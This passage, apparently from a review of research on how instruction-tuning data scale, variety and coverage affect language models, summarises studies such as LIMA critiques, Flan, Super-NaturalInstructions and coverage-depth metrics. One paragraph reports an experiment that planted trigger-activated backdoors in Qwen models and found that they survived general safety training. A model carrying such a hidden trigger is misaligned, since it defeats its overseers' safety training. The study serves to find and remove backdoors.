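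Training examples can raise the score in all of these cases, but the curves should have different shapes. A format is the same in every example, so a few examples should teach all of it. Learning to use an ability reliably might take more. Learning new facts has no natural end, because an example about one fact usually doesn't help the model learn the next. The hypothesis predicts that scores will flatten early because it attributes nearly all improvement to format.

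Using an ability is hard to distinguish from gaining one. If a base model solves a problem once in fifty attempts and the tuned model solves it every time, researchers can say that tuning added the ability or that it made the model use an ability it already had. Much of the argument about the hypothesis comes from this ambiguity.

### Four skills on a power law

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the prediction on tasks with checkable answers. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier where a dataset ran out, and compared them with the untuned models. Most runs used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tuned models with up to 70 billion parameters from both Llama families, but did fewer of these runs because of the cost.

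The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), programming, instruction following and "multihop" questions, which take two steps to answer. For example, to name the government post held by the woman who played a certain film role, the model must first identify the actress. The researchers measured instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They trained for it separately on two datasets: Conifer, whose prompts contain many constraints, and Dolly, whose prompts are ordinary requests such as how to start running.

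They fitted every curve with

P = a D^(1/b),

where P is the score in per cent, D the number of examples, and a and b constants. Each doubling of the examples multiplies the score by 2^(1/b), so a large b means slow growth. The table works out what their fitted constants imply for Llama 3 8B.

| Skill (training set) | b | Score at 100 examples | Score at 1,000 | Points gained from 1,000 to 2,000 |
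|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.66 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 4.5 |
| Multihop questions (SubQA) | 7.77 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 2.6 |
| Instruction following (Conifer) | 11.90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 3.3 |
| Instruction following (Dolly) | 21.12 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 1.4 |
| Programming (StarCoder Self-Align) | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 1.1 |

None of these curves levels off, but some are much steeper than others. On the programming test, doubling the training set adds about one point, or fewer than two of the 164 problems. In a study with only a few training-set sizes, that gain could easily look like flattening. The two instruction-following rows share a benchmark and a base model, so the difference between them comes from the data. A curve therefore reflects both how well the training set matches the test and how fast the model learns the skill.

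Like the logarithmic curve, this formula can only describe part of the real curve, because for mathematics it predicts scores above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples. The two formulas would also be hard to tell apart with six or fewer dataset sizes per curve. The rise itself seems reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues worried that GSM8K's test questions might have leaked into the pretraining data, so they repeated the mathematics test on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and saw the same trend.

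### What improves after the first hundred examples

To find out what the later examples were teaching, the researchers collected the wrong answers from the base model and from Llama 3 models tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o then labelled each one for errors of format, reasoning and, in mathematics, arithmetic. An answer could have several labels.

Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, so the hypothesis holds for format on these tasks. Scores kept rising after that because reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall up to the full set.

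Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors more closely than format errors, with r² values (the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for) of 0.98 and 0.93 for mathematics. The separate error counts are better evidence than these correlations, which add little because each apparently rests on four versions of one model and reasoning errors make up much of the total.

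A judge that looks mainly at format would miss the later gains. The researchers tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself, then compared the two on the task's test questions.

| Test | Correct, LIMA-tuned | Correct, task-tuned | GPT-4o prefers LIMA-tuned | GPT-4o prefers task-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
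| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

When GPT-4o judged math answers using the prompt from LIMA, it almost always preferred the model that got a third as many right as the other. The prompt is about helpfulness and doesn't include the correct answer. On multihop questions, GPT-4o's preferences did agree with accuracy. Preference scores can therefore be reliable for one skill and badly wrong for another, and a curve plotted from them may flatten just as the model begins to get more answers right.

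### New facts, by training and in the prompt

The strictest reading of the hypothesis is that tuning can't add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is.

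They started from two versions of the model, the base model and one already trained on multihop examples that contained none of the events. They then gave each version the facts either by training it on the direct questions and answers or by placing the relevant event in the prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 two-step questions each version answered correctly.

| Starting model | Without the facts | After training on the facts | With the fact in the prompt |
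|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Tuned on multihop examples | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Training did teach the model facts, and it could use some of them to answer questions it had not seen. This is still compatible with the hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, because a hundred facts are few compared with what a model learns there. The result matters more for how performance improves with additional data. The researchers needed an example for every fact, so a developer who wants to teach facts this way can't expect the gains to level off early.

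The multihop training also helped, though less than the facts did. It taught the model to combine two pieces of information, a skill that carried over to new events. It also raised correct answers to the direct questions from 8 to 32 before anyone supplied the facts. The base model must already have had information about some of the "new" events or been able to guess them, and tuning brought this out, much as the hypothesis predicts.

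Putting a fact in the prompt helped the tuned model more than including it in training. For the base model, the difference was only three questions in 100, which is well within chance. A third version, tuned on LIMA's examples and given the fact in the prompt, answered 48 of the two-step questions. It did better than the base model but much worse than the version tuned on two-step questions, which also had the fact in the prompt.

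### Chat, mathematics and code

Dong, Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba used the same method to measure three skills in LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023). They tuned the models on increasingly large shares of three datasets, which in full had 110,142 examples for mathematics, 86,060 for general chat and 20,022 for code. Mathematics and code scores are percentages, and GPT-4 graded the chat out of 10.

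| Share of the set | Maths, 7B | Maths, 33B | Chat, 7B | Chat, 33B | Code, 7B | Code, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 12.7 | 29.2 | 4.00 | 2.30 | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| 1/64 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 5.11 | 5.99 | 9.1 | 18.6 |
| 1/16 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 5.61 | 6.17 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| 1/4 | 43.4 | 56.1 | 5.85 | 6.66 | 11.6 | 25.6 |
| All | 49.1 | 57.9 | 5.88 | 6.63 | 18.4 | 26.8 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that chat levels off after roughly 1,000 examples, while mathematics and code keep improving. The chat scores broadly support this. The 33B model gained 3.7 points between 336 and 1,344 examples, then only 0.6 as the number of examples grew another 64-fold. Part of the early gain may come from longer training, however, because the researchers made three passes over every set, whatever its size. On the smallest chat set, the model received 63 updates at the batch size given in the main text, or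 about eight at the larger batch size given in the appendix. The 33B model scored below the 7B model at 336 examples, possibly because it had not trained for long enough.

Their conclusion about mathematics fits the small model better than the large one. The last 16-fold increase in data added 13 points at 7B and 3 at 33B. The dataset's construction may explain the difference. Other researchers had sampled many solutions from models for each of about 7,500 questions and kept the correct ones. A random quarter of the set would cover nearly all the questions, so the remaining examples would mostly add other ways to solve them. A weaker model may still benefit from these when a stronger one no longer does.

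The irregular code scores at 7B need no special explanation. The drop from 12.2 to 11.6 is a single problem out of 164.

Training on one skill barely improved the others. After training on all 86,060 chat examples, the 7B model solved 11.1% of the mathematics problems, fewer than it solved after training on 430 mathematics examples. A developer therefore can't judge whether a dataset is large enough by its total number of examples across skills.

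In a smaller experiment on questions about world knowledge, training 7B models on all of the data instead of a quarter of it raised the share of questions with a correct top answer only from 61.4% to 64.1%. The same models' F1 score, which also rewards listing all the correct answers and no wrong ones, rose from 22.6 to 33.5. The additional examples apparently taught the models more about giving complete answers than about the world.

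### Flattening at a poor level

Scores can also level off long before a model performs well. Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for Chinese on 200,000, 600,000, 1 million and 2 million examples. ChatGPT generated the examples from translated human-written seeds and graded the results on about 2,200 test instructions of 12 kinds.

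Brainstorming was best with 200,000 training examples, and translation was already good at that size. Rewriting did well with 600,000, and longer writing such as emails and articles improved up to 1 million. Extraction, classification, summarisation and answering factual questions were still improving at 2 million. Mathematics, code and step-by-step reasoning stopped improving after 1 million, at a level the researchers call far from satisfactory.

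They offer two explanations for the flattening in that last group: ChatGPT's mathematics and code examples contained too many errors, or the base model was too small. Dong and colleagues' results make the first more plausible, because their 7B model kept improving at mathematics when trained on solutions checked for a correct final answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies differ in language, base model and test. If bad examples caused the flattening, better examples might have restarted the improvement, but more examples of the same quality would not have.

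The smallest amount of training data in this study was 200 times the size of LIMA's training set, so any improvement over the first few thousand examples had already happened by that point. The starting model had also been instruction-tuned before, which may be why translation needed so little additional data.

Measuring loss on held-out text can rank the skills in yet another order. In their 2025 work on data mixtures, Li and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each skill with Llama 3.2 3B, and general instructions had the largest exponent and mathematics the smallest. By that measure, more data helped general instructions most, although Dong and colleagues found that chat leveled off soonest. The exponents are close, so the order may not be reliable. Both findings could also be right, because a model can keep getting better at predicting the text of chat responses after a judge has stopped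 seeing any difference in the responses it writes.

### The hypothesis measured in bits

These results seem to count against the hypothesis if it means that a few examples are enough to bring a model to its best performance. Raghavendra and colleagues read it that way, and so did Lambert. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives a different reading, under which many of the same results support the hypothesis.

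The paper defines a task as a set of inputs, such as mathematics problems, with a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

A second quantity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program when it can use a model with weights θ that doesn't count toward its length. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. "Superficial" here means that adapting the model takes little extra information.

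Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers built programs and measured their lengths, which gives an upper limit. Each program was a Python script plus the data it needed. Some included a prompt with a few examples, some included a compressed training set and tuned the model on it, and others included an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. The researchers tested the programs with SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on school mathematics, English-to-French translation and instruction following.

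Prompts did best among the shortest programs, training on a subset of the data at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. With a program of 1.2 million bits, the size of one small image file, Olmo 3 32B scored 78.4% in mathematics, about six points more than with the 545-byte program described earlier. Much longer programs did not do substantially better.

The researchers then compared checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% in mathematics. From the pretrained checkpoint, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long. From the finished assistant, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. SmolLM3's pretrained checkpoint reached its best score, 58.4%, with a program of 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model's own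 weights.

The researchers interpret this as post-training making existing abilities easy to reach. That seems right for much of the effect, but SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training, and no program they tried on the pretrained checkpoint reached that score. Either post-training added some ability or the search missed a better program. The researchers also point out that the post-training data included the training examples for the mathematics and instruction-following tests, which could explain part of the sharp drop in program length.

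Under this definition, a task can have a steep early gain followed by a long, slow rise, so LIMA's measurements and those of its critics may both be correct, but at different performance levels. The definition sets no threshold for how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial, because the researchers see no principled way to choose one.

This measure also doesn't count human examples, because it includes only the length of the finished program and not the data used to find it. An adapter trained on an entire dataset counts only as the size of its own weights, however many people worked on the examples. Text that the model already predicts well also takes few bits to store, although a person may have spent just as long writing it as less predictable text. A kilobyte of adaptation may therefore depend on thousands of human demonstrations.

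The paper cites LIMO and s1, two 2025 results on reasoning with small training sets, alongside LIMA as evidence that adaptation takes little data. Its own checkpoints, however, suggest that a small set is enough for a model whose earlier training has already made the skill easy to reach, and that the same set may do much less for a model at an earlier stage. The number of passes over the data also matters. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments on long reasoning, 400 examples were enough only after many repetitions.

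### Prompts against training

If tuning mostly brings out what a model can already do, then putting examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights, should work nearly as well, and for some purposes it does. A program of about 4,000 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. But *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports that training on more data did better than prompting once the programs could be longer.

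The comparison is by length, and the prompts contained far fewer examples than the training sets. It shows that a developer with a handful of examples should try putting them in the prompt, and that one with many can gain by training. It doesn't show which method is better with the same number of examples, such as 20. Raghavendra and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which instruction tuning on better base models could outperform examples in the prompt. In their own experiment on news events, putting the information in the prompt worked better when the model had already learned how to use it. However, a fact in the prompt applies only to the current question, and someone has to find the right fact first. In this experiment, the researchers supplied it.

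### Stronger base models need fewer examples

In all of these studies, a better starting model made the examples go further. Zhang and colleagues extended their power law for translation and summarisation to include the size of the model:

L = A X^(−α) D^(−β) + E.

Here L is the loss, X the number of parameters, D the number of examples, E the floor, and A, α and β constants. For a fixed loss, the number of examples needed is proportional to X^(−α/β). If α and β are equal, doubling the model's size halves the number of examples it needs. For tuning methods that leave most of the model's weights unchanged, Zhang and colleagues found α clearly larger than β, so doubling the size would cut the number by more than half. Full tuning had a larger β than these methods and gained more from extra data. Making the model larger usually helped more than pretraining it on more text, though they tested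 this only with models of up to 16 billion parameters, and some predictions for the largest were poor.

On mathematics benchmarks, a stronger base model can match or outscore a weaker one trained on many more examples. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate from their fits that Llama 3 8B needs about 2,500 mathematics examples to match the score Llama 3 70B gets with 100. Size is not the only factor, since Llama 3 8B scores 35.5% with 100 examples, while Llama 2 7B, an older model of nearly the same size, scores 21.5% with all 7,500. In the Alibaba experiments, LLaMA 33B with 1,720 mathematics examples slightly outscored LLaMA 7B with 27,535.

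Extra examples can still help a strong model. Raghavendra and colleagues report that larger models improve faster as data grows. In their Llama 3 fits for mathematics and multihop tasks, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples adds more points at 70B than at 8B. But relative to its score, the largest model in a family improved more slowly than the smallest in four of their six comparisons.

The newest evidence, on safety, comes from *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which measured the training compute needed to bring a bad behaviour below a fixed level in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute scaled as N^(−0.05) for false answers and N^0.48 for stated risky dispositions, where N is model size. Compute is roughly model size multiplied by the amount of training data, so the number of examples needed scales as about N^(−1.05) and N^(−0.52), respectively. A model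 ten times as large would need about one-eleventh as many examples to correct false answers and about a third as many to correct the dispositions.

Both trends appeared again in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they may not continue. Among the larger models, the compute needed grew almost in proportion to size, so added size saved almost no examples. The trend for false answers was also much weaker when Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error, so larger models needed fewer examples partly because they had less to correct. The result for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, was inconclusive. The tests also offered only two possible answers each, which makes them very different from open conversation.

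In one experiment from the same study, the content of the examples mattered a lot. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, in each model. When the trigger was known, training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor. General safety training without knowledge of the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five model sizes.

A model may also need fewer examples because it was already trained on a lot of assistant-style text. The checkpoint comparison in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* suggests this, because the finished assistants needed hardly any further adaptation for skills that post-training had covered. None of these experiments varied the amount of assistant-style text in pretraining, so they can't separate its effect from that of a larger or better model.

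Earlier assistant training can also make it harder to teach a model new facts. Raghavendra and colleagues tried to teach their news events to the finished Llama 3 8B assistant, which had learned to refuse questions about anything after its training data ended. It did poorly, and its behaviour got worse when they trained it harder to overcome the refusals, so they went back to the base model.

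## Variety of tasks and instructions

In the experiments described so far, training on mathematics examples did little to improve chat, and vice versa. Adding 30 dialogues improved LIMA more than a 16-fold increase in Stack Exchange answers improved the 7B model in LIMA's quantity test. Both results suggest that people's time is better used on new kinds of examples than on more of the same kind. Researchers have been testing this idea since 2021, at first by varying the number of training tasks.

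### What can vary

A task here means one kind of job, such as translating a sentence into French or deciding whether a film review is favourable. A study can vary the number of tasks, the number of examples of each task, the number of wordings of each task's instruction, the range of topics, or the difficulty of the examples. A dataset can be varied in one of these ways and uniform in another. For instance, LIMA's wikiHow examples had varied topics but only one form of prompt.

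The total number of examples says little about any of this. Each of these invented datasets has 10,000:

| Distinct tasks | Examples of each | What the dataset might contain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 reviews to classify, 1,000 sentences to translate, and eight more tasks like these |
| 500 | 20 | 20 reviews, 20 sentences, 20 recipes to shorten, and so on |
| 10,000 | 1 | A different request every time |

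The work people do also depends on how many tasks a dataset has. For ten tasks, they mostly write or check answers, but for 10,000 they also have to think of that many different things to ask. For *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks, many of them from existing datasets. What they wrote themselves was largely the instructions, which defined each task in 57 words on average. A batch of contributions typically went through four to six rounds of review over several days.

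Researchers don't agree on what counts as one task, so numbers from different collections are hard to compare. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) count 1,836 tasks in their own collection and 2,207 in *OPT-IML*. They estimate that 2,067 of the OPT-IML tasks also appear in their collection, more than the 1,836 they count there. OPT-IML counts a task again each time it appears in a different source.

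### More tasks, or more examples of each

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), a Google team grouped similar tasks into clusters, trained on one to seven clusters, and tested on three others. Average performance on the unseen clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference, and had not levelled off at seven. The team acknowledges that the grouping is partly subjective. The benefit also depended on model size. Training on about 40 tasks made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks.

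Wang, Mishra and colleagues separately varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task. They trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on up to 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 tasks from categories not used in training. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

The score rose logarithmically with the number of tasks and was still rising at 757. Adding examples of the same tasks stopped helping at 64 per task, or about 48,000 examples across 757 tasks, while the full dataset averages 3,106 per task. Adding tasks also adds examples, but the plateau at 64 per task suggests that the larger total doesn't explain the gain.

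More tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-Large scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter model, about four times as large, scored 48.4 after training on 128. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued in *ZeroPrompt* that model size matters less once a model has trained on a very large number of tasks. Wang and colleagues disagree because larger models kept scoring higher in their experiments.

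Training on a variety of tasks worked less well than training on the test tasks. The largest English model in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, with 11 billion parameters, scored 62.0 on tasks it had not seen in training. A model of the same size trained directly on those tasks, with 1,000 examples of each, scored 74.3. A developer who knows exactly which task a model will do should therefore start with examples of that task.

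*The Flan Collection* extends the count to 1,836 tasks. Google first used this collection to train a much larger model in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022). Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models of five sizes on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the whole collection. Every selection included the same eight tasks, so the team could also measure how performance changed on tasks the model had trained on. *OPT-IML* (2022) reports a similar experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model.

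| Experiment | Number of tasks | Practised tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 757 | Not measured | Still improving at 757 |
| Longpre and colleagues | 8 to 1,836 | Best at about 200, then worse | Still improving at 1,836, except in the smallest model |
| *OPT-IML* | 16 to 1,024 | No change | Improving overall |

Adding more varied training tasks soon stopped improving performance on the tasks the models had trained on, or never improved it. The larger T5 models peaked at a higher number of tasks and declined less afterwards, which fits the flat result for the 30-billion-parameter model. No experiment showed a clear end to the gains on unseen tasks, but each further gain required many more training tasks.

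*OPT-IML* also tests the effect of increasing the number of task categories used in training from 4 to 93. Scores on unseen categories rose when the prompt contained only an instruction, but were mixed and tended to fall when it also contained five worked examples. The four starting categories already contained 673 tasks, which left less room for improvement.

All of these experiments used standard language-processing tasks, most of which have short answers. The experiments measure whether a model can do an unfamiliar task from its description, and a model could improve at that without becoming a better conversational assistant.

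### Why a count of tasks can mislead

*The Flan Collection* combines several older collections. Longpre and colleagues left out each one in turn to test what it contributed. They weighted the sources equally in training and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training mix | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All sources | 47.3 |
| Without *Super-NaturalInstructions* (1,556 tasks) | 46.8 |
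| Without Flan 2021 (62 tasks) | 45.7 |

*Super-NaturalInstructions* supplies more than four-fifths of the tasks, but removing it lowered performance by only half a point. Removing the 62 tasks of Flan 2021 lowered it by three times as much. Longpre and colleagues warn that a model may gain little from training on many tasks from one source, and that going beyond 1,800 tasks may not help unless the new ones are diverse and well made.

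Existing data can sometimes supply new tasks without new human writing. Input inversion, for example, uses a dataset of questions and answers to train a model to write a question for a given answer. Without the inverted tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Flan model did just as well on tasks it had trained on, but its MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. Reusing old data therefore helped far more than 1,556 carefully reviewed tasks did in the leave-one-out test, although the two experiments used different training mixes.

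The form of the prompt matters too. Longpre and colleagues trained on some prompts that contained only an instruction and others that also included a few solved examples. When they left out the prompts with solved examples, MMLU accuracy fell by three points even on test prompts without solved examples.

### Another wording of the same task

Writing a second instruction for an existing task takes much less work than creating a new task. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports the results of training a model called T0 with different numbers of wordings per dataset, while keeping the datasets and the number of training steps fixed. One wording per dataset already improved performance on unseen tasks substantially. Going from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 test datasets and made the model less sensitive to phrasing on 7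 of the 11. These counts are weak evidence, because even if the extra wordings had no effect, at least 8 of 11 datasets would improve by chance about 11% of the time.

The Google team behind the cluster experiment found that extra wordings made almost no difference. The T0 researchers suggest that their result differed because their wordings varied more in length and style. One wording, for example, is written as if by a website administrator asking whether to merge two questions. Neither team tested this explanation.

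Training on many wordings in one style may not prepare a model for instructions in another. On the *Super-NaturalInstructions* test, T0 scored 32.3, barely above the untuned model of the same size, which scored 30.2. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's long, formal task definitions were too unlike T0's training prompts.

Puri, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?*, tried to estimate how many training examples an extra wording of a task's instructions is worth. Graduate students, sometimes using automated tools, wrote an average of 4.6 variants of the instructions for each of 426 tasks. The researchers then trained small models either on the original instruction alone or on all the variants.

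To calculate how many examples a wording is worth, they trained a model on several wordings with 5% of the available examples. They then estimated how many examples a model with one wording would need to get the same score, and divided the number of extra examples by the number of wordings. For example, if a model with five wordings and 300 examples does as well as a model with one wording and 1,300 examples, the five wordings have saved 1,000 examples, so each is worth 200.

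| Training and test | Worth of a wording, at 5% of the data | At 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on one task | 456 examples | 460 examples |
| Trained and tested on eight tasks | 94 | 58 |
| Tested on tasks not used in training | 152 | 280 |
| Average | 234 | 266 |

Puri and colleagues summarise these figures as about 200 examples per wording. The figures behind this average vary eightfold, and it applies only when examples are scarce. In their single-task experiments with T5-base, a model trained on 5% of the data scored below 1 out of 100 with one wording and 76 with several. With all the data, the scores were 79 and 83. Extra wordings helped most when the model would otherwise have failed almost completely, and larger models today rarely start out that weak.

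Part of the gain may also have come from extra training. If the researchers paired every example with every wording, the model with five wordings saw five times as many training pairs. However, they also divided the examples among the wordings as a check, and they report that the resulting model was still competitive with one trained on all the examples with a single wording. Puri and colleagues tested only two small models, so the figure of 200 is a poor guide for developers using modern models.

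### A million examples of string rewriting

None of these experiments fully separates variety from the other ways real datasets differ. Zhang, Wang and Charton avoided this problem in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) by using an artificial task whose variety they could control exactly.

Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model must apply it to the leftmost match in an input. Given the rule "iss becomes art", for example, it should turn "mississippi" into "martissippi". The researchers trained small models from scratch on one million examples each, varying only the number of different rules, and tested them on 100,000 examples with new rules.

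| Different rules | Examples of each rule | Result on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | More than 3,300 | Always failed |
| About 400 | About 2,500 | Sharp change from failure to success |
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 or fewer | Always succeeded |

A likely explanation is that a model trained on few rules can memorise what each one does, but with many rules it does better by learning to read them. The exact threshold is uncertain even for this task, because the paper puts it at about 400 rules in one place and about 500 in others.

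The models needed varied rules as well as many of them. In another experiment, the researchers restricted the strings in the rules to one of three patterns (repeated letters, repeated groups of letters, or mirrored groups). Models trained on one pattern could apply new rules of that pattern but scored zero on rules with less restricted strings, no matter how many rules they had seen. Combining the two kinds of repetition didn't help. The models began to succeed on the less restricted rules once the training data included all three patterns and more than 500 rules.

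Variety in the inputs also mattered. The researchers tested models on inputs in which the string to replace appeared between 1 and 20 times. A model trained on 500 rules scored zero if the string had always appeared exactly once in training, and 62% if the number of appearances had varied. With only 200 rules, varied inputs made no difference.

Real datasets are usually uneven, with a few common tasks and many rare ones. When the researchers spread the million examples very unevenly over 1,000 rules, the models stopped generalising, probably because many rules appeared too rarely to help. The uneven spread barely affected models trained on 10,000 rules or more. This suggests that developers don't need as many examples of rare tasks as of common ones, provided the dataset has enough different tasks overall.

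To check whether the result held for larger models, the researchers also tuned Llama 2 7B on a harder version of the task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. With 40,000 training examples in total, more distinct instructions again led to better results on new instructions. With few instructions, the model was right only when no change was required. With 9,000 instructions, halving the number of examples evenly across instructions did no harm.

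These tests are strong evidence that variety can matter when the number of examples is fixed, but much weaker evidence of how much variety an assistant needs. A base model has been trained on millions of requests and answers from the web, whereas the small models in the main experiment had no pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that their setup may leave out the effects of pretraining and natural language, so 400 is not a target for the number of instructions to commission.

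### From rules to real datasets

Later that year, the same three researchers tested a setting closer to practice in *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024). They tuned Mistral 7B to apply rules of algebra, such as rewriting a difference of two squares as a product. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more rules again improved accuracy on rules the model had not seen.

They then replaced part of a programming dataset with Alpaca, a synthetic collection of general instructions, and tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model, on the mixture. The table shows the model's average score on four programming tests.

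| Programming examples | General examples | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 |
| 75,000 | 0 | 66.4 |

A small amount of general data helped, but a larger amount erased most of the gain. All four mixes with 1,000 to 4,000 general examples beat the code-only set, which is stronger evidence of a benefit than any single comparison would be. The mixed set's lead over 75,000 programming examples is much weaker evidence, because it is only 0.7 points and one of the tests has just 164 problems, so chance alone could produce it. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) similarly reports that non-programming instructions improve performance on code.

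To train a general assistant, the researchers added examples from broader datasets to UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, programming and logic problems. A model trained on 10,000 UltraInteract examples and 10,000 from OpenOrca scored 44.9 on their overall measure, while one trained on 80,000 UltraInteract examples alone scored 41.7. They conclude that variety matters more than quantity.

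The paper's own results support a narrower claim. Most of the advantage came from IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, on which the model trained on the 20,000 mixed examples scored 43.9 and the one trained on 80,000 similar examples scored 24.7. Without IFEval, the model trained on the larger set did better, scoring 51.6 against 49.0. The broader data taught the model to follow instructions that UltraInteract rarely contains, but more problems of the same kind continued to improve its other skills.

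The experiments with real datasets also infer variety from the examples' sources. Alpaca and OpenOrca differ from the datasets they were added to in subject, answer length, tone and format, and any of these could affect the scores. The researchers plotted numerical representations of the instructions' meaning and found that the datasets formed separate clusters. The clusters confirm that the content differs but don't show that this difference caused the gain. LIMA's comparison of Stack Exchange with wikiHow has the same weakness.

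In the rewriting and algebra experiments, a program generated every example in the same way, so the researchers could change only the number of rules. Variety meant the number of rules, and every answer was either right or wrong. The objection that nobody has defined diversity therefore doesn't apply to these results, but it does apply when someone extends them to ordinary requests, because there is no obvious way to count the different rules in a set of such requests.

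### Measuring coverage and depth

In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) try to measure variety directly in real data. They describe a dataset by its coverage (the range of subjects and tasks it includes) and its depth (how much a model can learn from each example). They argue that a model can learn nearly everything in a group of very similar examples from the most informative one. Adding another similar example would then help only if it had greater depth.

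To measure coverage, they converted each example into a list of numbers representing its meaning and placed all the examples on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a 500-by-500 grid and counted the squares containing more than one example.

For depth, they tuned a model on a small random sample and measured how much this improved its predictions of each remaining response. Their formula is

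depth = (δ / T) × k,

where δ is the drop in loss on the response, T its length in tokens, and k the number of skills or pieces of knowledge that an automatic tagger assigned to the example. Dividing by length stops long answers from scoring highly just because they are long. The researchers then ranked each example against its neighbours on the map, so that creative writing, where losses are generally higher, would not automatically count as deeper than mathematics.

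They drew 36 datasets of 20,000 examples from a pool of 2 million, varying coverage and depth separately, and tuned Llama 3 8B on each. They fitted the results with

log L = β₀ + β₁ log D + β₂ log S,

where L is the loss on held-out examples, D the relative depth, S the coverage, and β₀, β₁ and β₂ constants. Both β₁ and β₂ were negative, so greater depth and wider coverage went with lower loss. Together they accounted for more than 70% of the variation in loss between datasets, although all the datasets were the same size.

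This is a better test of variety than comparing named datasets, but the formula was fitted to only 36 datasets and may predict new ones less well. The held-out examples also came from the same pool as the training data, so a training set that covers more of the pool will resemble the test more closely. The result therefore doesn't show that wide coverage helps with requests unlike anything in the pool. The map also adds some distortion, because the method that flattens it preserves which examples are neighbours much better than how far apart they are.

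*Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage with tags instead of a map. A model tagged about 7 million examples with the skills and knowledge each one requires, and 21,378 distinct tags remained after cleaning. The team treated examples with rare tags as useful for coverage and those with more than four tags as complex, then used both kinds as starting material for synthetic data.

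They also compared versions of Llama 3 8B tuned on different public datasets. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the version tuned on 6.47 million examples from GenQA won 9.1% of comparisons, while the version tuned on 300,000 examples from Magpie won 22.7%. Size alone didn't determine the result, but the comparison can't show that coverage did, because the datasets also differ in how their answers were written and the judge may score longer answers higher. Several people worked on both the map and the paper by Du and colleagues, yet the two papers measure coverage differently.

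## Quality of examples and whether a person must write them

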